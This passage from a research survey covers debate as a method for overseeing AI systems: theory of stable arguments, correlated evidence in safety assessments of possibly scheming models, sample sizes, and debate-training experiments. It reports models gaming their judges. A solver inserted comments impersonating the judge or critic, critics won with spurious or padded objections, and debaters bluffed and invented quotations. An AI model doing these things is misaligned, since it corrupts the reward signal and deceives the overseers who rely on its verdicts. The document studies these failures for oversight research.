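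The restriction also excludes some true claims. If the developer sets the limit for ρ at 4, Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers. If only 55 papers support the assumption, the claim is still true, but an honest Alice loses every debate about it. She would do better to answer "no" and say that 66 papers fail to support the assumption. Only 44 fail to support it, so 22 of her labels would be false, and Bob would catch her in one debate out of three. Li and colleagues' proof that honesty is the best strategy applies only when Alice has a stable argument for the truth, so it doesn't cover this case.

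A developer could reduce Alice's incentive to lie by repeating the debate and rejecting her answer if Bob catches her once. Over twenty debates, her lie would go uncaught about one time in 3,300. The developer could also raise the limit to 10, which would let Alice defend the 55 papers honestly, but Bob would then need more debates to catch a lie.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The number that Bob compares with the limit is the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's argument, a measure that theorists developed to study how much of its input an algorithm has to read. A "block" here is a set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice's labels for all of them were wrong. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight with which he can do this:

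ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ (over i in B) tᵢ ≥ 1 for every block B

In the example with 66 papers, every block contains at least 17 papers. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17 ≈ 3.9. He then picks a paper with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false labels must form a block, since correcting them would change the answer. That block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob picks a false label with probability at least 1/ρ.

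For any rule of the form "at least k subclaims must be true", where Alice says that m are true, the calculation gives

ρ = m / (m − k + 1)

| Argument | Subclaims needed (k) | Subclaims Alice calls true (m) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse evidence | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Papers, all in support | 50 | 99 | 2.0 |
| Papers, two thirds in support | 50 | 66 | 3.9 |
| Papers, 55 in support | 50 | 55 | 9.2 |
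| Ten-step program | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Papers, a bare majority | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A chain of steps is the extreme case because every step has to be true, so its ρ equals the number of steps. A vote with a wide margin has a ρ of about 2, no matter how many pieces of evidence it includes.

When Alice's labels are correct, this ρ is also the smallest one that satisfies the definition of stability. Stability measures how large an error about the conclusion Bob can spread thinly over the subclaims, while fractional block sensitivity measures how easily a random check finds errors. Thinly spread errors are hard to find at random, and a standard theorem about linear programs shows that the two numbers are equal.

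### Arguments several levels deep

Each paper Alice cites may itself need an argument, so she and Bob repeat the procedure on the paper he picks. Bob's chance of catching a lie over d levels may be as low as 1/ρᵈ, so the number of debates needed grows roughly as ρᵈ.

If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, checking everything takes 99³ = 970,299 judgments at the bottom level. If ρ is 4, a single debate that checks at random catches a lie at least one time in 4³ = 64, and 293 debates catch it at least 99% of the time. Each debate needs one human judgment, at the end.

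Most of this saving disappears if the arguments are fragile. If each level needs a bare majority of 50 out of 99, the work grows from 4³ to 50³ = 125,000, which is still about an eighth of the work of checking everything.

### What the newer rules gain

The rules of Li and colleagues discourage each lie separately instead of on average, and also give Bob one method that works whatever strategy Alice uses. In prover-estimator debate, his best reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways, so he may have to learn a new one whenever she changes how she argues. Li and colleagues expect the single method to make training more stable, but they support this with theory, not experiments.

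Bob's task is easier as well. With 99 papers, the factor 2³ᑫ in the older limit on his computation has 90 digits. For a majority vote under the newer rules, he only has to count Alice's labels and pick one. More complicated rules could still require a lot of computation, because the number of blocks he has to consider may grow very quickly with the number of subclaims.

### A limit on what any rules can do

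Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better without new assumptions. Suppose every split in an argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the questions at the bottom are all different. To reach the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whichever way the truth lies, Bob and the judge together must put at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

questions to the human oracle. For three levels with a ρ of 4, being right 90% of the time takes at least 0.8 × 64, or 52 questions.

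To see why, suppose that Bob and the judge ask m questions, chosen as cleverly as they like. There is always some set of answers at the bottom such that changing them would overturn the conclusion, but Bob and the judge ask about any of them with probability at most m/ρᵈ. If those answers were different, Bob and the judge would therefore usually see exactly the same things and reach the same verdict. This is true even if Bob is honest, both can see the whole argument, and Alice may tell them anything she likes.

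This seems to conflict with the circuit debate, in which a million gates all had to be right and the judge read only 23 bits. But Bob found the faulty gate by himself in that debate, using unlimited computing power, and the 23 bits don't include his search. Li and colleagues' limit does include it, because it counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's.

The proof also treats human judgment as a black box, which the debaters can question but not look inside. For computer programs, theorists have found much more powerful methods that do look inside the program. Li and colleagues think it implausible that these would work for people, since someone would need to "read the code" of human judgment. They leave open whether a milder assumption about how people judge could help, or whether Bob could make more use of his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

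### Where stable arguments come from

According to Brown-Cohen and Irving, an argument has a stable version if every claim that people judge at the bottom of it has enough independent evidence. To construct that version, they borrow a method from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the 1950s how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by duplicating the parts and taking a majority vote.

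Suppose an argument has ten steps that must all hold, and each rests on one independent piece of evidence that is right 90% of the time. All ten hold only 35% of the time. If each step instead rests on the majority of eleven such pieces, a step fails about 0.03% of the time, and all ten hold 99.7% of the time. The second argument needs 110 pieces of evidence instead of ten, but no piece has to be more reliable.

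Voting works here because the errors are scattered. Brown-Cohen and Irving presented this result before the correction, and the corrected definition lets Bob claim that the errors cluster. He can say that six of the eleven pieces of evidence for one step are false, so the step fails, and that every choice of step and six pieces is equally likely. He then has to doubt each piece by only 6/110, or about 5.5 percentage points, to leave the whole argument no chance of being right. The ρ of the 110-piece argument is about 18, compared with 10 for the bare chain. Voting therefore protects a chain against scattered honest mistakes, but it doesn't make the chain stable against an opponent who can claim any pattern of errors. Ruling out clustered errors requires knowing that the pieces of evidence are independent.

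### Three reports with one source

Suppose an insurer, a newspaper and the landlord each report that the warehouse flooded. Each would report a flood 90% of the time if there had been one and 10% of the time if there hadn't. If the reports are independent, a judge who starts with even odds should multiply the odds by 9 for each report, which gives 729 to 1 in favor of a flood. The chance that there was no flood is then about 0.14%.

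Now suppose that all three are repeating what the night watchman told them, and that he is as reliable as each of them seemed to be. The judge then has only one piece of evidence, so the odds are 9 to 1 that there was a flood, and the chance that there wasn't is 10%. That is 73 times the chance the judge would calculate by treating the reports as independent. A hundred more reports based on the watchman's account wouldn't change the 10% figure.

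The checks in a debate could easily miss this. If Alice's subclaims are that each report describes a flood, all three are true, and the judge will confirm whichever one Bob picks. The argument's ρ is 1.5, the same as for three independent reports, because ρ depends on the voting rule and Alice's labels, not on where the reports came from. Leaving out one report at a time doesn't help either, since the remaining two still agree.

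The fault is in the rule that two reports are enough to establish a flood. Li and colleagues assume that the agreed rule gives the right answer whenever the subclaims have the right answers, and that people can easily verify this. They allow the rule to reject any breakdown that is too hard to verify, even if it might be correct. A judge who learned that all three reports cite the watchman should reject the two-out-of-three rule, but if nobody mentions the watchman, the judge has no reason to object. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that anyone who relies on independent evidence needs some reason to believe it is independent. They leave open whether a judge with three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

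### Ten papers with one assumption

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where shared sources would be much harder to find than a watchman's account. AI companies may use AI agents to research whether the next generation of AI is safe. Someone would then have to combine the results to estimate the probability that the next system is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective.

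In their example, an agent has written ten papers, and each gives some evidence that the next system isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI systems come to behave as they do. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 in 1,024 and the probability to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, that the papers would then be worthless, and that their results don't bear on whether the theory is right. The probability of scheming is then

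0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

or about a hundred times higher, even if every paper is correct given its assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. The agents may be copies of one model with the same training data, the reviewers may share biases, and the papers may use the same methods or concepts. It is easy to spot when two papers use the same technique, but some connections appear only among three or more papers. For instance, if two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the tosses match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. The pattern of correlation can also change suddenly. If the next system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that relied on it being unable to do so would fail at the same time.

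According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate and other existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine evidence of this kind. Debate as first proposed breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose conclusion is true if all its parts are true. In a safety assessment, each part yields a probability, and someone has to work out how these probabilities depend on each other. Even a smaller question, such as how relevant an experiment is, may need a judgment on which experts disagree.

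Prover-estimator debate partly answers this objection, because Bob can state how likely subclaims are to be true or false together. Ten papers have 1,024 combinations of true and false, which a computer can handle, but 99 papers have about 6 × 10²⁹. More importantly, the debaters must still agree beforehand on how the papers bear on the conclusion. If the rule they agree on leaves out a shared assumption, accurate probabilities for every paper will still lead to the wrong answer. So the objection still applies to the kind of evidence that Bowkis and colleagues have in mind.

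Relying on fewer papers could simplify the problem, but if an agent selects them, people have to trust its judgment about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. People could check these more carefully than thousands of papers. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much they had captured. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether AI agents can make accurate predictions about sets of correlated events, and comparing new oversight methods on tasks where experts know the answer and the judges don't.

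### Stability against compactness

A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes, who had run the debates about physics puzzles, replied that an argument has to be both stable and compact, and that "these trade off against each other". In her view, the key question is how quickly the debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest as it moves down the tree. She added that the 2025 definition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

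The corrected definition doesn't rule such arguments out, but they still take many debates to check. Take a proof with 1,024 steps. If Alice presents them all at once, ρ is 1,024 and there is one level. If she repeatedly splits the proof in half, each level looks stable because its ρ is only 2, but she needs ten levels, and 2¹⁰ is also 1,024. Either way, Bob may find the one false step only about once in a thousand debates. If Alice has 1,023 separate pieces of evidence for a claim and all of them are sound, a majority vote has a ρ of just under 2 and needs one level. Both arguments are about the same size, but a random check is about 500 times more likely to expose a lie in the second.

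Most claims don't come with a thousand separate pieces of evidence, and finding more makes the argument longer. Irving replied to Barnes that Alice must also know the correct answer to every subclaim. Without this requirement, a mathematical trick would make stability easy to achieve. Theorists can rewrite a problem in terms of a polynomial whose value at one point follows from its values at many other points. Each set of points then provides separate evidence for the answer, but Alice would have no practical way to find most of those values.

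In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau of UK AISI suggested a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a proof from a textbook, and the judge would decide whether the book uses one particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof, so the honest debater couldn't win by finding a mistake. It would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

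## How much data do testing and training need?

Pfau's textbook questions could show how often honest debaters find stable arguments, but only if there were enough questions to tell a real effect from luck. The number needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time after consultancy and 80% of the time after debate. To detect that gap, an experimenter needs about

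n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgments in each condition, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% (the significance level). The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real (its power).

| Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate | Judgments per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 7,200 |
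| 75% | 80% | 1,100 |
| 75% | 85% | 250 |
| 75% | 90% | 100 |

Few experiments with people come close to 1,100 judgments per condition. In the hidden-story experiments by Michael and colleagues, 19 people produced 413 judged sessions between February and August 2023, with 76 to 154 in each of four conditions. At that pace, 2,200 judgments would have taken about three years. If the true gap between debate and consultancy was ten points, an experiment as small as theirs would find a significant difference only about half the time. They did find one, but significant results from small samples tend to overstate the effect.

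Their comparison with GPT-4 as debater, which found no advantage for debate, is even weaker evidence. It used 87 debates and 76 consultancies, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 points worse with debate to 10 points better. These results don't rule out a gain as large as the one with human debaters.

Experimenters need fewer judgments if they use the same questions for debate and consultancy, because an easy question is then easy in both. Suppose only debate leads to the right verdict on 10% of questions, only consultancy does on 5%, and the two agree on the rest. About 470 questions are then enough to detect the five-point gap. An AI judge can judge both versions of a question without carrying anything over from the first, but a person would remember it, so different people have to judge each version.

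Asking more people about the same few questions helps less than adding new questions. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human verdicts, about 20 per question. If verdicts on the same question had a correlation of 0.2, those 953 would provide only about as much information as 200 independent verdicts.

### The 90 per cent target

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues first planned to test debate statistically. They intended to show debates to many workers on the online job marketplace Mechanical Turk and compare the results with the workers' accuracy before they saw anything and after they read one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers hurried, and even when the team switched to able, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, the debates didn't work reliably.

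Barnes and colleagues then set a much higher target. Judges should identify the right answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, as it does in the theory, and a slight improvement on a baseline wouldn't show that. They also noted that the new target was much quicker to measure.

A few debates can refute a claim this strong. Suppose the team runs 20 debates and rejects the rules if judges get five or more wrong. This would happen in only 4% of such experiments if judges are right 90% of the time, but in 95% if they are right 60% of the time. Confirming the target takes more debates. The team would need at least 29, all judged correctly, to reject an accuracy of 90% or less at the 5% level. Even then, a dishonest debater may discover a better trick in the next debate. The team therefore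 planned to try harder questions, run more debates and offer a bounty for defeating the rules once they seemed reliable. A dishonest strategy that reliably won on even one question would count as a negative result.

The 90% target is a poor guide to partial progress. Rules that raised accuracy from 60% to 88% would miss it, although many developers would be glad to have them. The target also requires questions with very few wrong or arguable official answers. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters whether the official answers were right. The debaters considered 10% of them arguable and another 3% probably or definitely wrong, so a judge could expect at most about 92.5% accuracy. Even an excellent set of rules might miss a 90% target on those questions.

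### Many shallow debates or a few deep ones

In 2025 Irving complained that later experiments were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes replied in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Rather than larger samples, she favoured well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a standard of very high reliability. If the aim is only to beat a baseline by a significant margin, she wrote, experimenters need a large sample and "therefore each example needs to be cheap / shallow". Irving agreed, and said that the high standard had set her experiments apart from some of those that followed.

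The time judging takes supports her view. At an hour each, 2,200 judgments take more than a year of one person's working time, while 20 take half a week. A team that needs 2,200 judgments will keep its debates short. But an obfuscated argument takes many rounds to build, so the problem may never arise in short debates. A large sample helps the team detect small changes in average accuracy, but it doesn't help them detect a failure that the debate format rules out.

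Choosing between two sets of rules that both work fairly well still requires large samples. A 20-debate test would have missed the two-point gain in the training experiment described below. That experiment used an automatic judge, which can give thousands of verdicts for little money, so people could spend their time on the few deep debates that Barnes wants.

### Running out of good questions

With automatic judges, usable questions are scarcer than judgments. Elasky and colleagues went through many public datasets before they found usable ones. They dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and Omni-MATH because too many of the reference answers were wrong, and kept a set of olympiad mathematics problems only after correcting its answers. They dropped ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, HumanEval+ and the first version of ARC-AGI because their models already solved nearly every problem that had a correct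 reference answer.

Errors in the answer key make real differences in judges' accuracy harder to detect. If 10% of the key's answers are wrong, a judge who is 80% accurate appears to be 74% accurate, and one who is 75% accurate appears to be 70% accurate. The gap shrinks from five points to four, and the number of judgments needed per condition to detect it rises from 1,100 to about 2,000.

A saturated benchmark leaves few errors for debate to expose. If a model solves 95% of the problems, an experimenter needs 2,000 of them to collect 100 wrong solutions. Label errors also do more damage. If 5% of the labels are wrong too, half of the solutions marked as errors are correct, and a critic who correctly approves them loses credit.

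Experimenters therefore look for questions of middling difficulty. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, kept questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in one to four of eight attempts. A stronger model may solve the same questions every time, so the pool has to be replaced as models improve. The logic tests by Elasky and colleagues used only 120 puzzles. With 120 judgments in each of two separate groups, an experiment can reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more. Elasky and colleagues found gains close to that size, but they could easily have missed a smaller real gain.

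### Datasets made for testing oversight

The collection of expert-checked solutions by Recchia and colleagues directly addresses the problem of labels. Experts marked 2,432 of its 2,653 samples as reliable, meaning that the questions and answers are unambiguous and ready to use. The reliable share is 98% for Python programs, but 70% for adversarially chosen medical questions and 63% for Lojban.

More than half of the reliable samples are Python programs. The law part has only 40 solutions, in sets of four, so it covers about ten questions. The experts labeled all 522 sentences in those solutions, which gives an experimenter much more detail about each debate, but ten questions are too few for a general conclusion about legal reasoning. Recchia and colleagues explain that such data is rare because accurate labels for errors in long arguments are expensive and slow to produce.

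Another way to get more from a limited set of questions is to change what the experimenter measures. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for training. A judge who believed whatever a model said would score over 90% on school mathematics, because that is how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer in their trial. Yet such a judge would give the model no reason to be honest. They propose the agent score difference

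log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer when the model argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer when the model argues for that instead. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and a calculator available only to the debaters. Debate gave honesty the largest advantage, and consultancy did worse than leaving the judge to decide alone. The sample is small, as they acknowledge, and the problems are easy. The measure also requires questions with known answers, and it assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood lies in roughly the way a dishonest model would.

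### Three supplies for training

Training uses up questions, verdicts and human judgments, and a developer can run short of one while having plenty of the others.

Training questions are much easier to collect than test questions because they need no answer key; the judge's verdict provides the reward. Arnesen and colleagues used 1,252 questions about stories to train a small model to debate. Training questions must still leave the model something to learn, however, and realistic research problems are harder to find than puzzles.

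Training needs far more verdicts than questions. For each question, Arnesen and colleagues ran two debates and had the model write two alternative speeches at each of its two turns. Each debate therefore had four endings to judge, and each of the two rounds of training needed about 10,000 verdicts. If each verdict took a person ten minutes, all 20,000 would have taken more than 3,000 hours. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, generating the arguments for one question cost about $500, and having an AI judge all of them cost about $3.

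Human judgments are the scarce data, and a developer needs them to train the AI judge, or at least to check that its verdicts match what careful people would say. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts because the unmodified model was overconfident in its probabilities and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. The verdicts came from experiments by Michael's and Khan's teams, and the size of those experiments suggests there were on the order of a thousand verdicts. That was enough to improve the judge's accuracy and calibration.

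A thousand human judgments may be enough for questions about short stories, where most judges look for a decisive quotation. That figure is a poor guide to how many a developer would need for research proposals, where people's judgments take longer and vary more. Nobody has a stock of judgments about proposals left over from earlier experiments.

### Training debaters on mathematics

The fullest published test of debate as a training method is the August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

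One model played both debaters under different instructions. Alice solved the problem, Bob criticised her solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. If six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Using eight verdicts made the reward less erratic than using one.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with training in which Alice faced the judge without a critic. In a third version, a program rewarded her for matching the reference answer. Only that version used the reference answers in training, and its results show roughly how well the model could have done with perfect feedback.

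| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after debate | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats the model's several answers to each problem as independent, when the problem's difficulty affects all of them. The figures also come from only three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the true answers.

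#### Accuracy that lasts

After accuracy peaked, it stayed near its highest level with debate but declined without a critic. This difference matters more than the two-point advantage, because real tasks have no answer key to show when to stop.

To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

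MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions it accepts and rejects. Suppose 73 of 100 solutions are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the right solutions and 7 of the 27 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.58. Later it accepts 71 of the right solutions and 22 of the wrong ones. Alice's average reward has risen from 0.70 to 0.93 although her solutions are no better, and the judge's MCC has fallen to 0.27.

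Kenton and colleagues saw this pattern when there was no critic. Alice learned to add comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When Bob took part, Alice didn't develop these habits, and the judge's MCC took much longer to fall.

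Debate was slower. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) by three quarters to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch of training data went to improving Alice's solutions.

#### Word limits

The stability depended on limiting how much Bob could write. In early trials without a limit, his critiques grew longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge took length as a sign of quality. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. At 150 words he became more aggressive and used bold type, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

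A limit of 150 words may be enough to point out a skipped step in a solution to a competition problem, but it would leave little room to explain why an experiment's design is subtly wrong. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and say that future work will need less restrictive ways of balancing the game.

Bob's instructions mattered less than his reward. One version told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often confirmed them early in training but rarely by the end. Some of his late objections identified real gaps in Alice's reasoning, and others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real.

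Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, which made it easier to exploit. Adding a third turn, in which Alice replied to Bob, let the weak judge train the model nearly as well as the normal judge did with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra turn. The longer debates were not more honest. Bob bluffed and invented quotations, and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations.

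#### Tricks that work on every question

A model can learn the training questions instead of the skill, so Kenton and colleagues kept half of their problems out of training. When the reward was based on the true answers, the model got noticeably more reward on the training problems than on the held-out ones. When the reward came from the judge, the gap was much smaller.

The likely reason is that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while a method for solving one mathematics problem may not work on the next. Training on only a fifth of the problems supports this explanation, because performance on held-out problems fell sharply when the model learned from true answers but only slightly when it learned to please the judge. A larger supply of questions would therefore improve a model's mathematics without protecting the judge. This is worrying for debate because, from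 even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, a model could learn a trick that works on every question.

#### Learning slowly from true answers

A developer who has some known answers might use them to train a better critic. Kenton and colleagues tried this with Alice's solutions fixed. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones well when they rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

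Bob could therefore tell good solutions from bad ones, but he had trouble getting the judge to believe him. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its first opinion. Either way, more answer keys would not have solved the problem. Alice's mistakes also made Bob's task harder here than in ordinary debate, where he only ever has to argue that she is wrong.

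### When the critic exploits the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent project that trained a Qwen model to debate easier mathematics problems. Solutions also became more accurate during that training, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the project limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text), which artificially created room for improvement.

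Training can improve solutions even as the judge's verdicts get worse. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject 60% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones. The judge is then wrong about most of the right solutions, but Alice is still four times as likely to win with a right solution as with a wrong one, so she keeps learning to give right solutions. A developer could tolerate this if they only wanted better solutions, but not if they also used the debates to decide which answers to trust.

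In both projects, an unrestricted critic took over the game, as Bob did in the trials without word limits. The projects differed in their models, rules and problem difficulty, so comparing them can't show which of these differences kept the judge reliable.

#### A cheaper substitute for training

Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to test debate rules without paying for full training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or another model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model then gave the probability that each solution was right. From this stock, the researchers could calculate what would happen if the solver drew n solutions at random and submitted the one that did best with the judge. The probability of submitting the solution ranked r-th from the bottom out of N is

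(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the method chooses the judge's favourite solution about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a random choice. Varying n simulates stronger or weaker training, and the same method works for critics.

The main test covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. In programming, selecting solutions that the judge favored raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Replies improved results further in programming and the puzzles but worsened them in the proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

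Selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference to the accuracy of the chosen solutions. If that held in real training, a developer could use a fixed critic instead of training both opponents, but Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary trials that fixed critics did no better than no critic. They concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

Differences in method may explain the conflict. Arcadia Alignment selected solutions one question at a time, so the solver couldn't discover a trick on one question and carry it to the next, which is how Alice's impersonations spread. A fixed critic may be good enough against the best of ten ordinary solutions but useless against a habit developed over thousands of rounds. Arcadia Alignment acknowledge this limitation and say that their results don't settle whether training the critic helps. With only 28 questions, they could also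 have missed a small benefit.

One of their examples shows why verdicts alone are weak evidence that a critic works properly. A program used a formula to predict how many steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. One critique tried several small cases and found no failure, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique showed that the formula wrongly gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The critique said the correct value was 4, but it is 5: one step to the first neighbour, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other. The judge was right that the program was wrong, but accepted an incorrect proof of it.

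### Why old judgments go stale

UK AISI's safety case proposes that developers keep training a system while people use it. A developer who does this can't rely on human judgments collected at the start, because the continued training changes the debaters, and the judge then has to evaluate arguments unlike any that people have assessed.

Arnesen and colleagues saw a mild version of this. Their judge was trained on debates and consultancies by people and GPT-4 models. When it judged consultancies by the small model they were about to train, it sided with the consultant only 36% of the time, although half the consultants were defending the right answer. They suspected that the speeches' unfamiliarity or lower quality made the judge too sceptical. A judge that was too trusting would be more dangerous, because training would push the model towards arguments that the judge wrongly accepts.

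Elasky and colleagues describe the same weakness in ordinary training from human feedback. Human labels are expensive, so companies usually collect them in advance. The labels then describe the behaviour of an earlier model and apply less and less to the current model as training continues.

The number of new judgments needed depends on how sure the developer wants to be. To show with 95% confidence that the judge's error rate is below 1%, people would have to check about 300 of its verdicts and find no mistakes. If each check took an hour and the developer repeated the test weekly, the checking would occupy seven or eight people full time. A judge with an error rate of 0.5% would still fail about 78% of these tests, because a single mistake is enough to fail. To avoid rejecting good judges, the developer would need a larger sample.

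The sample has to come from current debates, since those contain the claims the debaters now use to win. It also has to arrive quickly. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, impersonating the judge went from new to nearly universal within a third of the training, so a check at the halfway point would have come too late.

A second AI judge can give some warning, between human checks, that a model has learned to exploit the judge it was trained with. Arnesen and colleagues showed their debates to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had learned to exploit one particular judge. This check takes no human time, but it can't detect tricks that work on both models, so people would still have to catch those.

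## Which requirements conflict, and what is given up?

Checking a judge's verdicts requires knowing the correct answers, but developers want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows. Other requirements also conflict. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell list nine requirements and warn that one experiment might not be able to meet them all, so experimenters have to choose which to give up.

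### Known answers and open questions

An experiment that uses only questions with known answers shows nothing directly about the open questions that need debate.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a partial remedy called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which an AI model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts, who only check the results at the end. For example, people without medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, which doctors would then assess. In a debate experiment, the non-experts would be the judges. They are in the position everyone would be in with a system that outperforms the best experts, except that experts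 can still catch their mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. Their participants chatted with a model instead of judging debates, and published answer keys replaced the experts. On specialised exam questions, participants were right 57% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the model, whose own best score was 66%. On questions about long stories that they had five minutes to read, they scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, and the model's best score was 67%. Published estimates of expert accuracy are 90% or higher on both tasks.

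Sandwiching suits debate well. Bowman and colleagues point out that even a normally helpful model has to mislead when it argues for a wrong answer, so judges get practice against a capable opponent. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software design, where the user can't fully say what they want or check what the model builds.

But sandwiching can't test errors that the experts would miss too. If a system knows more than any doctor, its worst medical advice may look sound to doctors, and the experiment would count it as correct. The 2022 experiment also left out a harder part of the problem, which is deciding when a method is reliable enough to use. Participants didn't have to decide this for themselves because they saw the right answer after each question. The decision would have been difficult, since on the 84 exam questions where their combined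 vote had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

The non-experts may also know things that the model doesn't, though this advantage shrinks as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods had seemed to succeed, and concluded that such knowledge probably helped.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that scientists solved after the model's training data ended, because the experimenter can look up the answer but the model can't have memorised it. These questions are more realistic than exam questions, but the debaters may not know the answer, and each result becomes unusable once newer models have trained on it.

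### Hard for the judge, clear to the experimenter

A good judge must be able to follow a difficult argument, but someone that able may already know the answer. Bowman and colleagues dropped two of their ten participants for this reason. One scored 84% on the exam questions without help and the other 89% on the timed stories, both better than the model. Dropping them kept the questions hard for the judges, but also made it harder to notice when a model's help is useless.

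When questions are made harder for the judge, the experimenter may no longer be sure of the answer either. One solution is to plant the error. *Tampered ML* (2026) gives AI models pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments that differ by a single deliberate flaw, so the experimenter knows which proposal is worse. The task is still hard for leading models, which missed many of the flaws. Their choices depended on which proposal came first, and they favoured detailed, conventional-looking designs even when the detail or the convention was the flaw.

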